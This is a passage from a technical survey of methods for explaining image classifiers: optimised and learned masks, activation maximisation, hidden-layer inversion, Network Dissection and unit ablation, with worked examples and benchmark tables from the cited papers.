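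I-GOS (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2019) changes the search direction instead. Like Integrated Gradients, it averages the gradient along a path, in this case from the current masked image to a fully blurred one. With a black baseline, the average gradient of the test function is (0.5, 0.5, 0). This outweighs the size penalty, so the search starts to remove the first two pixels. I-GOS helps the search get unstuck in such cases and converge faster, but it still relies on smoothness penalties to prevent artefacts.

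### Fixing the area

It is hard to say what the balance between size, smoothness and score means, because the three have no common unit. A different λ₁ gives a different mask, with no clear reason to prefer either. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fix the area in advance and ask which region of that size keeps the score highest:

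m_a = the smooth mask of area a that maximises S_c(masked image)

They repeat the search for several mask areas and report the smallest one whose score reaches that of the original photograph. They call the result an extremal perturbation. In a photograph of a porcupine, about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole.

To enforce the mask's area, the program sorts the mask values and compares them with a list of zeros and ones in the right proportions. For example, a mask with values 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2 should cover half of a four-pixel image. The sorted values are (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9) and the target is (0, 0, 1, 1), so the penalty, which is the sum of the squared differences, is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.22. A very large weight on this penalty forces the values close to 0 or 1. The program builds the mask from overlapping soft discs and takes the highest value at each pixel, which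 keeps the mask smooth without lowering the ones.

In theory, no smaller mask can reach the same score, but this holds only if the search finds the best mask of each size, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee. The method also needs more computation than RISE. Fong and colleagues used 1,600 steps for each of six areas, or 9,600 forward and backward passes per photograph.

They measured how often the highest point of each heatmap fell on the object, after adding up masks of four sizes and blurring the total:

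| Method | VOC, VGG-16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG-16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6% | 69.6% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| Plain gradient | 76.3% | 72.3% | 37.7% | 35.0% |
| RISE | 86.9% | 86.4% | 50.8% | 54.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 90.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0% | 88.9% | 51.5% | 56.5% |

Extremal perturbations did better than RISE in all four columns, but Grad-CAM did better than extremal perturbations in three of them with a tiny fraction of the computation. The advantage of an extremal mask is its clear meaning, since it shows how much of the photograph is enough for the classifier to produce the original score.

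### Training a network to draw the masks

Dabkowski and Gal moved the search into training. They trained a second network to draw a mask for any photograph and class in one pass, using the objective

λ₁·TV(M) + λ₂·AV(M) − log f_c(kept region) + λ₃·f_c(the rest)^λ₄

TV measures the mask's roughness and AV is its average value. The third term rewards masks that keep enough of the image for the classifier to recognise the class, and the fourth rewards masks that select a region whose removal prevents recognition. After training on 250,000 ImageNet photographs, the masking network could process more than 100 images per second. Given the correct label, its masks for a ResNet-50 had a localisation error of 36.7%, close to the 34.3% of a VGG network trained with bounding boxes.

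At first, the mask network ignored the requested class and always covered the dominant object. Dabkowski and Gal fixed this by requesting an absent class 30% of the time and rewarding an empty mask. But the problem points to a wider risk that the masks' crisp outlines reflect what the network learned about objects from many thousands of photographs more than they reflect the classifier. The masks did vary somewhat with the classifier. Those for AlexNet were larger, while those for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were very similar to each other.

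In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train a heatmap network called AHA directly on the deletion and insertion scores. Both scores depend on sorting regions by importance, and sorting has no useful gradient because a small change in a value usually leaves the order unchanged. During training, AHA therefore assigns each region partly to several ranks, according to how close its value is to each rank's target. The grid of regions changes size and position at random, which makes it harder for the network to exploit quirks at particular pixels. A user can also run a few extra training steps on a single difficult photograph.

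The table gives averages over ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and three ways of replacing pixels. TIS removes sets of patches from a transformer, and MDA optimises the ranking separately for each image.

| Classifier | Method | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.014 |
| ViT-B/16 | Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
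| ViT-B/16 | TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.167 |
| ViT-B/16 | MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.645 |
| ViT-B/16 | AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| ViT-B/16 | AHA, three extra steps | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.547 |
| ConvNeXt Small | Grad-CAM | 0.275 | 0.627 | 0.004 |
| ConvNeXt Small | AHA | 0.174 | 0.591 | 0.005 |
| ConvNeXt Small | AHA, three extra steps | 0.158 | 0.608 | 0.313 |

On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, AHA had much better deletion scores than Grad-CAM but worse insertion scores, even with the extra steps. The times also exclude training, which took about 4.5 hours on four graphics cards for ViT-B/16. With training included, AHA takes less total time than MDA after about 1,200 heatmaps and less than TIS after about 14,000.

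AHA has an obvious advantage on the two scores it was trained to optimise. On ROAD, a related test that fills removed regions less conspicuously, AHA scored 0.555 to MDA's 0.498. On MAS, which also depends on the size of the attributions, MDA scored higher, at 0.497 to AHA's 0.471.

Another experiment supports the worry about trained explainers. Schinagl and colleagues retrained ViT-B/16 with a small white circle in every photograph of sunglasses, so it learned the circle as a shortcut. The AHA network trained on the original classifier still highlighted the usual features of sunglasses, and its heatmap moved to the circle only after extra training steps with the altered classifier. A hospital that updates its classifier without retraining the explainer could therefore get convincing heatmaps that reflect the old classifier.

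### Searching without gradients

In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) search for a region using forward passes alone. They divide the photograph into about 64 superpixels, which limits how fine the mask's patterns can be. There are still 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 of the 64. Their method TRACE draws 32 random sets of eight, keeps the seven highest-scoring sets and makes their superpixels more likely in the next draw. After five rounds, it returns the best set found. A second method, CoPAIR, merges the superpixels into larger groups and tries the most promising pairs.

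To rank the whole image, a greedy search continues from this set and repeatedly adds the superpixel that improves the result most. These are the scores for photographs that a ResNet-101 classified correctly:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.622 | 0.248 |
| IGOS++, a successor to I-GOS | 0.484 | 0.356 |
| Greedy search alone | 0.841 | 0.130 |
| CoPAIR, then greedy search | 0.839 | 0.145 |
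| TRACE, then greedy search | 0.848 | 0.142 |

Greedy search does much better than the older methods, partly because it builds its ranking from the same kind of masked images that the test uses. TRACE adds only 0.007 to the insertion score and makes deletion slightly worse, though it cuts forward passes from about 4,080 to 3,730. It helps more on CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer trained to match images with captions, where it raises insertion from 0.843 to 0.868.

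Gu and colleagues measured time in seconds on a different task, correcting a multimodal language model's false answers about which objects a photograph contains. Showing Qwen2.5-VL-3B only the regions in TRACE's mask corrected 255 of 270 answers, and the method took 15.8 seconds per case. IGOS++ corrected 196 and took 22.0 seconds. TRACE looks for a mask that makes the right answer likely, so a corrected answer shows that part of the photograph supports it, but not why the model got the full photograph wrong.

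The best region also changes with the size requested. On 100 photographs with CLIP ViT-L/14, Gu and colleagues compared the four highest-ranked superpixels in TRACE's set of eight with the set it chose when limited to four. On average, only 43% matched. Sampling noise may explain part of the mismatch, but duplicate evidence would also produce it, since several different regions can each be enough for the label.

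## Synthesised images

Activation maximisation creates a whole image without a photograph, whereas an optimised mask can only hide or keep parts of an existing one. A program changes the image's pixels until a hidden unit's activation or a class score is as high as possible. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) compare this to a neuroscience method in which researchers look for the stimulus that makes a brain cell fire most strongly.

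A search guided only by the network rarely produces a recognisable image, so nearly every method adds some rule about what images should look like. A stronger rule makes the image more realistic, but also makes it harder to tell which parts came from the network.

### Gradient ascent on the image

The program starts with a blank or random image x, runs the network and calculates the gradient of the chosen unit's activation a at the pixels. This is the same backward pass that produces a saliency map, but here the program uses the result to change the image:

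x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

where η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this hundreds or thousands of times with the network's weights fixed. To make a picture of a class, Simonyan and colleagues looked for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They had trained the network on photographs with the average photograph subtracted, so they started from an image of zeros and added the average back at the end.

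*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* synthesised images by maximising the raw class score, because the probability of "dog" can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Maximising the probability instead gave less clear images. *Feature Visualization* found the same, but suggests that optimising through the softmax may simply be harder.

A linear score shows what the formula does. For S = 3x1 − x2 and λ = 0.5, the program maximises

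3x1 − x2 − 0.5(x1² + x2²)

The derivatives of the penalised score are 3 − x1 and −1 − x2. Both are zero at (3, −1), so the best image is the same as the weights. Halving the penalty weight λ gives (6, −2), the same picture with twice the contrast, and without a penalty the values grow without limit. Kindermans and colleagues described a drawback of linear models that also applies here, which is that an input can have a large weight without containing any signal. If the score is x1 − x2 and the second input only cancels a distractor, the synthesised image is (1, −1), although only the first input contains signal.

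For the three-pixel test function with λ = 0.5, the synthesised image is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Saturation is not a problem because the search starts from an empty image, where the gradient is (1, 1, 0). But the synthesised image does not show that pixel 1 alone would have been enough. If the search starts from random noise without a penalty, pixel 3 also keeps its random starting value because its gradient is always zero.

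### Why unconstrained images look like noise

An unconstrained search for an image that scores highly in a deep network usually produces fine-grained static. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) reports that direct optimisation quickly produces unrecognisable images that the network classifies with over 99.99% confidence. Many tiny changes add up to a large effect on the score, as they do with optimised masks that exploit a network's weaknesses. Training on photographs does little to prevent this, because the training data contain no such images.

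The reason the patterns are so fine is less obvious, but *Feature Visualization* attributes part of the effect to layers that skip pixels. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls under two filter positions and the others under only one. The gradient therefore has a checkerboard pattern, which the program adds to the image at every step.

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski et al., 2015) suggests another cause. In the first layer of the networks they examined, the five filters for the broadest edge patterns had an average activation of 90, and the five for the finest patterns only 5.4. A second-layer unit that uses both kinds equally needs weights about 17 times larger for the fine patterns, and these weights amplify the gradient for fine detail on the backward pass. Yosinski and colleagues call this explanation tentative,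 and *Feature Visualization* says that the patterns are not fully understood.

### Penalties and blurring

The weakest remedies discourage extreme or fine-grained pixel values. After each gradient step, Yosinski and colleagues apply an operation r that makes the image slightly more regular:

x ← r(x + η · ∂a/∂x)

They combined four such operations:

- Shrink every pixel value slightly, which has the same effect as Simonyan and colleagues' penalty.
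- Blur the image every few steps.
- Set the pixels with the smallest values to zero.
- Set the pixels that contribute least to the activation to zero, using gradient times input to estimate the contributions.

"Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization" compared images made with 300 random combinations of settings and selected four combinations. The preferred one shrank pixel values very slightly and applied a blur one pixel wide on every fourth step, without setting any pixels to zero. The four combinations gave noticeably different pictures of "gorilla", some with fine detail and others with only sparse outlines. The network was the same each time, so these differences in style came from the settings. The settings were also chosen to give recognisable images, so the fact that the images are recognisable is weaker evidence about the network than it seems.

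Blurring also suppresses real edges and textures, so a synthesised gorilla without fine fur doesn't show that the network ignores fur. A black background may only mean that the program set weak pixels to zero. However, some of the synthesised beetles had coherent structure across more than 100 pixels, which a one-pixel blur could not have created. Yosinski and colleagues conclude that a classifier learns more about the layout of objects than it needs to distinguish the classes.

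### Jitter and frequency space

Shifting the image randomly before each step removes patterns that depend on exact alignment. For example, if a filter (1, −1) moves two pixels at a time over stripes with values 1, −1, 1, −1, its response is 2 at every position. Shifting the stripes by one pixel changes the response to −2 everywhere, so the responses cancel over many random shifts. A large shape remains because such a small shift barely changes it. In *Feature Visualization*, each of the 2,560 steps shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, resizes it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

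The article also has the program use a Fourier transform to store the image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine ripples. Natural photographs have much more energy in the broad waves, so the program gives those a larger scale. Suppose a broad wave has a scale of 1 and a fine one 0.1. With plain gradient steps, the scale enters twice, once in the gradient and once in the conversion back to pixels, so the same gradient on the image moves the fine wave only a hundredth as far. Fine detail can still build up if the gradient keeps adding to it.

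In theory, this rescaling changes how the search reaches the best image, but not which image is best. In practice, it seems to lead the search to different images, and *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether it only speeds up the search or also acts as a constraint. The program also uses the correlations between colours in the training photographs, which partly accounts for the natural-looking colours in its images.

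*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) found that this approach still produced images with too much fine detail when applied to a vision transformer. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The paper's method, MACO, fixes all the magnitudes at their average over natural images and optimises only the phases, because people recognise objects mainly from phase. It needs only two random changes to the image, cropping and added noise.

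Fel and colleagues removed parts of the method one after another and measured the effect. The FID score measures the distance between the synthesised images and real photographs of the same classes, so a lower score is better. The transparency mask fades out areas that received little gradient during the search.

| Method | Class score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 5.12 | 211.0 |
| Without the transparency mask | 5.05 | 208.1 |
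| Also without cropping | 8.18 | 299.2 |
| Also without noise | 11.7 | 324.5 |
| Frequency-space method from *Feature Visualization* | 3.22 | 259.0 |
| The same without random changes | 12.4 | 312.5 |

The images with the highest class scores are the least realistic. A realistic picture is therefore only the highest-scoring image that the search found within its constraints. MACO takes half of the numbers that define the image from photographs. This could hide some of the faults that an engineer is looking for, and Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing a spurious feature may require a picture that departs from the natural spectrum.

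### Learned image generators

The strongest of these remedies restricts the search to images that another network can draw. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator G that turns a list of numbers y, called a code, into a realistic picture. Their program changes the code instead of the pixels, maximising

a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

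The gradient passes back through the classifier to the image and then through the generator to the code. Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained the generator to reconstruct photographs from the hidden activations of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. Codes from CaffeNet's convolutional layers produced repeated fragments of objects, while those from its first fully connected layer produced whole objects, probably because each number in that layer can affect the entire image.

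The pictures looked almost like photographs, and this realism could have come from the classifier or the generator. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. The first classifier's altered images had their quarters shuffled, the second's had their colour channels swapped, and the third's were blurred. With the same generator as before, the pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours and blur, while most pictures for the ordinary classes looked normal.

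They also investigated why the synthesised images of some classes, such as "school bus", didn't show the whole object. Only 2% of the training photographs of school buses showed the standard view of the whole bus. When they moved the standard views of five such classes into separate classes and retrained the network, the synthesised images for the new classes showed the whole object.

These experiments show that large differences between classifiers appear in the generator's pictures, but they don't show where any particular detail came from. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that grass in the picture for "lawn mower" is a sign that the unit has learned to respond to grass. That inference is weaker with a generator trained on ImageNet, because the generator may have learned to draw grass around lawn mowers. The generator also drew faces poorly, and its pictures were worse for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50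 than for CaffeNet. ResNet-50 is an accurate classifier, so a poor picture may only mean that the generator and classifier don't match.

### Inverting a hidden layer

To invert a layer with activations Φ(x), the program starts from noise and minimises

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² + λR(x)

where x₀ is the photograph to match and R penalises unnatural images. Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced this approach for convolutional networks in 2014, with a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. The result shows one image that the layer can't distinguish from the photograph. Anything that differs between the two is information the layer has lost, apart from errors in the search.

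The hidden ReLU in the test function outputs 0 for every image in which the first two pixels add up to at least 1, including (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). An output of 0 shows that there was enough evidence, but not which pixel supplied it or what pixel 3 was. Many images therefore match the activation equally well, and inversion with a penalty on large pixel values returns (0.5, 0.5, 0) because that image has the smallest penalty.

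Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a decoder network to predict a photograph from a layer's activations in a single forward pass. When several photographs fit the same activations, a decoder trained on squared pixel error predicts their average, which looks blurred. It can also fill in missing details from what is common in its training photographs. The decoder's output is therefore a guess at the original photograph, whereas optimisation produces one image that fits the activations.

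In the eight-layer network of Zeiler and Fergus, the input has 150,528 numbers and the first layer has 290,400 after pooling, enough to store almost all the detail. The fifth layer has only 9,216, so many different images must share the same activations there, though natural photographs are a small part of all possible images and their activations may still differ. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which decoders reconstructed photographs far better from low layers than from high ones. Low layers keep colours, edges and exact positions, while fully connected layers lose much of the fine detail but keep more general information, such as the number of objects and their rough positions.

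*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) compared inversion methods on the deepest features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On a structural similarity scale where 100 means identical images, Mahendran and Vedaldi's method scored only 7.5 and Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder only 15.9. The decoder's higher score may come from what it learned about photographs in general.

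Networks trained against adversarial changes usually give cleaner inversions. In an ordinary network, the program can match the target activations by adding faint patterns that people can't interpret. Adversarial training makes the activations less sensitive to such patterns, so the program has to draw larger, visible shapes. Fel and colleagues note that fine-grained noise is less common in pictures synthesised from these networks. The improvement comes from the training rather than the inversion procedure: when Shu used a procedure developed for adversarially trained networks on the ResNet-50, that procedure scored 7.6, almost the same as Mahendran and Vedaldi's. A clean inversion of an adversarially trained network therefore doesn't show what information an ordinary classifier keeps.

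### Do synthetic and natural images take the same route?

Even a recognisable picture may activate a unit in a way that photographs never do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first showed that someone with access to a network can exploit this deliberately. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1 that makes a new unit A respond to feathers in photographs but look like a doughnut detector in synthesised images. Let F be the activation of the existing feather unit and D that of the doughnut unit. An added classifier outputs E = 1 for photographs and E = 0 for synthesised images, and k is a large constant. The circuit can be written as

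A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

Geirhos and colleagues changed the synthesised image for every unit in a network's last layer, in one version to the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They added a classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthesised images. Each altered unit adds two responses, the original response F and a substitute response D, and a large constant k suppresses whichever one doesn't match the type of image. If D = 2, F = 5 and k = 100, a photograph gives 0 + 5 and a synthesised image gives 2 + 0. The classifier was 99.49% accurate, partly because the search for a synthesised image starts from noise and every image along the way looks artificial.

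A second trick did not need such a classifier. Synthesised images activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so the team added units that stay inactive below that level. The synthesised images for all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 were then nearly identical, and the network's accuracy didn't change. Either trick could mislead an outside auditor who relied on synthesised images.

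Few networks contain such circuits, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary Inception-V1. They synthesised images for its output classes with the method from *Feature Visualization* and compared the activations these images produced in every layer with those produced by photographs. They scaled similarity so that 1 was typical of two photographs of the same class and 0 of photographs of different classes. The synthesised images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their similarity rose only in the last third. In many of the earlier layers, photographs of cats were about as similar to synthesised cats as to photographs of aeroplanes or flowers.

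Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a picture can have unusual colours and textures and still show the right object. But the similarity stayed low in layers that *Feature Visualization* describes as responding to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these pictures don't explain how the network processes photographs. They tested one network and one method, so other methods may do better. They recommend showing real images alongside synthesised ones, and using the synthesised ones to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

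They also prove limits on what the most and least activating images can reveal. Suppose a user knows both images and their activations, and wants to predict the activation for a new image. A guess halfway between the two known activations is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no other rule is guaranteed to do better, and the user can't be sure which of the two extremes the new activation is closer to.

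Two weighted sums are enough to show the problem, with pixel values limited to between 0 and 1:

- f = 0.9x1 + 0.1x2
- g = 0.1x1 + 0.9x2

Both f and g are highest at (1, 1) and lowest at (0, 0), with the same values there, so their pictures are identical. But the image (1, 0) scores 0.9 on f and 0.1 on g. Simonyan and colleagues' penalty with λ = 0.5 would distinguish them, because it returns the weights, (0.9, 0.1) for f and (0.1, 0.9) for g. This helps only if the user already knows that the score is linear. The proof shows that the pictures can give a reliable answer for constant functions and linear functions of a single input, but not for convex functions or increasing functions. Like the impossibility theorem for heatmaps, it describes the worst case, and a trained network could be more predictable.

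### Matching the statistics of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) makes an image whose hidden activations have the same distribution as those of real images, instead of looking for the highest activation. The real images are random photographs of the class being visualised or, for a hidden unit, the image patches that activate it most strongly.

The program sorts the activations of each feature map for the synthesised image and a real one, then compares them in order. Suppose a map has the values (5, 0, 2, 1) for the synthesised image and (0, 1, 1, 4) for the real one. The highest synthesised value, 5, gets the highest real value, 4, as its target, and so on. The targets are (4, 0, 1, 1), and the average squared difference is (1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5. Sorting ignores where in the real image each activation occurred but preserves the number of strong activations. An image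 covered in dogs' eyes therefore gets a large penalty, because a real photograph activates an eye detector in only a few places.

To explain a hidden unit, VITAL multiplies each activation by its relevance to that unit, which it calculates with layer-wise relevance propagation. Without this step, the image for a beak detector could include grass because birds often stand on grass.

Görgün and colleagues tested how often the network and, separately, CLIP recognised the intended class. DeepInversion, an earlier method, also uses activation statistics but raises the class score directly.

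| Images | ResNet-50 itself | CLIP, ResNet-50 images | ViT-L-32 itself | CLIP, ViT-L-32 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-space method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 24.9% | 17.5% |
| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 29.9% | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 89.6% | 56.0% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – | 65.8% |

MACO did much better in Fel and colleagues' own tests, where six other classifiers each recognised at least 82% of the images it made for a ResNetV2. The two studies used different networks and image sizes, which may partly explain MACO's low scores here.

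VITAL's pictures look more realistic largely because the method optimises them to produce activations like those of real images. This should also make the network process them more as it processes photographs, but because the method enforces the match, a good result on Geirhos and colleagues' test would be weaker evidence than it would be for other methods. A VITAL class picture shows how the network represents typical photographs of the class, so it may include features that the network detects but that barely affect the class score. Activation maximisation produces uglier pictures, but each one directly tests what raises the score.

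### Rebuilding the evidence in one photograph

Shu's adjoint inversion starts from a single photograph and makes a picture for each feature map in the last convolutional stage. The program sends the map's activations back to the pixels through the network's derivatives. Between stages it rescales the signal, using a few learned constants that Shu trained to make the combined pictures resemble the original photograph. To show the evidence for a class, it adds up the pictures V_i, using the classifier's own weights:

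class picture = Σ_i w_i · V_i

This resembles class activation mapping, with pixel-level pictures in place of coarse feature maps. The pictures for single feature maps showed most of the scene, as did the sum over the maps with positive weights and the sum over those with negative weights. When Shu added the two sums, the background largely cancelled and the object remained. For example, if two feature maps have values of (6, 5) and (5, 5) for the object and background, and weights of 1 and −1, their weighted sum is (1, 0).

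Shu concludes that every deep feature map stores information about the whole scene. The evidence is limited because the backward signal passes through derivatives that depend on the photograph at every layer, so some of the scene may come from earlier layers and not from the feature map. Guided backpropagation redraws the photograph for a similar reason, even in an untrained network. This dependence on the photograph also makes the comparison with other inversion methods uneven. Adjoint inversion scored 41.7 for similarity on ResNet-50 and the decoder scored 15.9, but the decoder received only the deepest features.

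The class picture can also serve as a heatmap if each pixel is replaced by its magnitude. Shu compared this heatmap with three class activation methods on ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network, using photographs of birds and pets. The first two columns show how often the brightest point fell on the animal, and the last two show how well the heatmap overlapped the animal's outline.

| Method | Peak on bird | Peak on pet | Overlap with bird | Overlap with pet |
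|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 61.4% | 37.9% | 40.1% | 29.4% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 70.5% | 34.7% | 34.5% | 24.5% |
| Score-CAM | 54.4% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 47.0% |
| Adjoint inversion | 88.8% | 46.0% | 31.9% | 42.8% |

Adjoint inversion also had the best insertion and deletion scores, beating the best competitor by 13.4 and 24.5 points on birds and by 7.1 and 18.7 on pets. The heatmap's weak overlap with the birds suggests that it concentrates on small parts of the animal, which may be enough for the classifier. However, using only the size of each value discards its sign, so evidence for and against the class can look the same.

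Shu also removed feature maps to test the pictures' link to the classifier. For one photograph of a Birman cat, the program ranked the maps by how much of their picture fell on the tail, and Shu then used this ranking on all the Birman test photographs. With 70% of the maps removed, the probability of "Birman" was 0.61 when the tail-focused maps were removed first, 0.88 when they were removed last and 0.83 when the order was random. The pictures therefore contain some information about which feature maps affect the classifier's output. The background may cancel only in convolutional networks, since the full sum for a vision transformer was no more concentrated on the animal than its positive and negative parts were.

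## What hidden layers respond to

A synthesised image shows a pattern that excites a hidden unit, but the pattern may not occur in any photograph. Researchers can study a unit more directly by displaying its weights, displaying its feature map for one photograph, or searching a collection for the image patches that excite it most.

### Filters, feature maps and patches

Only the first layer's weights form a readable picture. They apply directly to the pixels' colours, so each filter can be shown as a tiny colour image, often of an edge or a colour contrast. Second-layer filters combine feature maps, so their weights don't correspond to colours.

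A feature map, displayed as a greyscale image, shows where in a photograph a filter responded, but not what it responded to. The deepest maps have so few positions that they show only a rough location.

Patches come closer to showing what excites the filter. Zeiler and Fergus searched ImageNet's validation photographs for the nine strongest activations of each feature map they displayed. Second-layer maps responded to corners and coloured edges, and third-layer maps to textures such as mesh. Some fourth-layer maps responded to dogs' faces or birds' legs, and some fifth-layer maps to whole objects, such as keyboards in many positions. But a patch also contains things that had no effect on the unit. The nine patches for one fifth-layer map seemed to have little in common until another method, the DeconvNet projection, showed that the map responded to the grass in the background.

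### The DeconvNet projection

The projection traces a single activation back to the pixels:

1. Run the network on the photograph and record which position held the largest value at each max-pooling step.
2. Keep the chosen activation and set all others in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at its recorded position, with zeros around it.
4. Rectify: set negative values to zero.
5. Apply the transposed filters, which spread each value over the inputs that the filter had read, in proportion to its weights.
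6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer down to the pixels.

For example, suppose the filter (1, −1) slides over three inputs and gives two responses, and pooling keeps the second, which is 3. Unpooling gives (0, 3), rectifying leaves this unchanged, and the transposed filter gives (0, 3, −3). If there is another layer below, its rectifying step sets the −3 to 0.

A crisp projection is weak evidence by itself of what a feature map responds to, because the recorded positions can be enough to reconstruct the photograph even in an untrained network. Zeiler and Fergus therefore checked their projections with the grey square from their occlusion test. The feature map's activity fell sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the projection. This supports the structure's location but not its fine detail.

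Zeiler and Fergus also used these displays to improve AlexNet, whose first layer had filters of 11 by 11 pixels that moved 4 pixels at a time. The filters were a mixture of very fine and very broad patterns with little in between. The second-layer projections contained aliasing, false patterns that appear when a program samples an image too sparsely. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first-layer filters to 7 by 7 pixels and the step to 2. The top-5 error on ImageNet's validation photographs fell from 18.1% for their copy of AlexNet to 16.5%. Some of this gain may have come from the new network's larger step in the second layer and additional connections in layers three to five.

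### Network Dissection

Inspecting patches by hand is slow for a network with thousands of units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling with a collection of images in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit, the program finds the threshold that only the top 0.5% of its activations exceed. It enlarges the unit's feature maps to the size of the images, marks every pixel above the threshold and compares the marked area with each concept:

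IoU = pixels in both areas / pixels in at least one of them

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels where a unit is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. The program counts these pixels over the whole collection. If a unit is active on 100 pixels, the concept covers 400 and they share 80, the IoU is 80/(100 + 400 − 80) = 0.19. The unit is labelled with the concept that gives the highest IoU, and it counts as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

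The fixed threshold limits the score. Even if all 100 active pixels lay inside the concept, the IoU would be only 0.25. The cut-off is also lenient. With 20 shared pixels, the IoU would be 20/480 = 0.042, which is enough for a label even though 80% of the active area lies outside the concept.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) compared automatic labels with human descriptions of the units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The table shows how many units people could interpret, what some of those units responded to, and how often raters accepted each kind of label.

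| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Colours | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Textures | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Objects | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Human label accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Automatic label accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The automatic labels are least reliable in the early layers, where the collection has too few words for simple patterns. Raters described one fourth-layer unit as "horizontal lines", while the program labelled it "crosswalk".

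*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the 0.04 cut-off is surprisingly low and that only a small fraction of units in a ResNet pass it. Only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. Bau and colleagues had partly answered this objection in 2017, when they found that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors but not which networks have more of them. ResNet had the most and AlexNet the fewest, and networks trained on scenes had more than those trained on objects.

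They also tested whether single units match human concepts better than mixtures of units do. They applied a random rotation that replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 weighted sums of them. Later layers can undo the rotation, so the network can classify exactly as before, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Single units therefore match human concepts much better than random weighted sums do, although other weighted sums could match them better still.

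### Switching units off

A unit may respond to snow without the classifier using that response. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested for this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* by setting units to zero in a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene and measuring the lost accuracy. The 512 units in the network's last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, often with several units per concept. A segmentation network marked where each concept appeared in the images, but its own average IoU on objects was only 23.4%, so some labels may be wrong.

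The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows how well the network distinguished ski resorts from other scenes (chance is 50%) and how often it chose the right scene from 365 options.

| Units switched off | Ski resort or not | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
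| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All 492 others | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes followed the same pattern. Switching off the 20 most important units for a class lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while switching off the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues chose the units using training photographs and measured accuracy on different ones, so the units weren't picked because they happened to matter for the test photographs.

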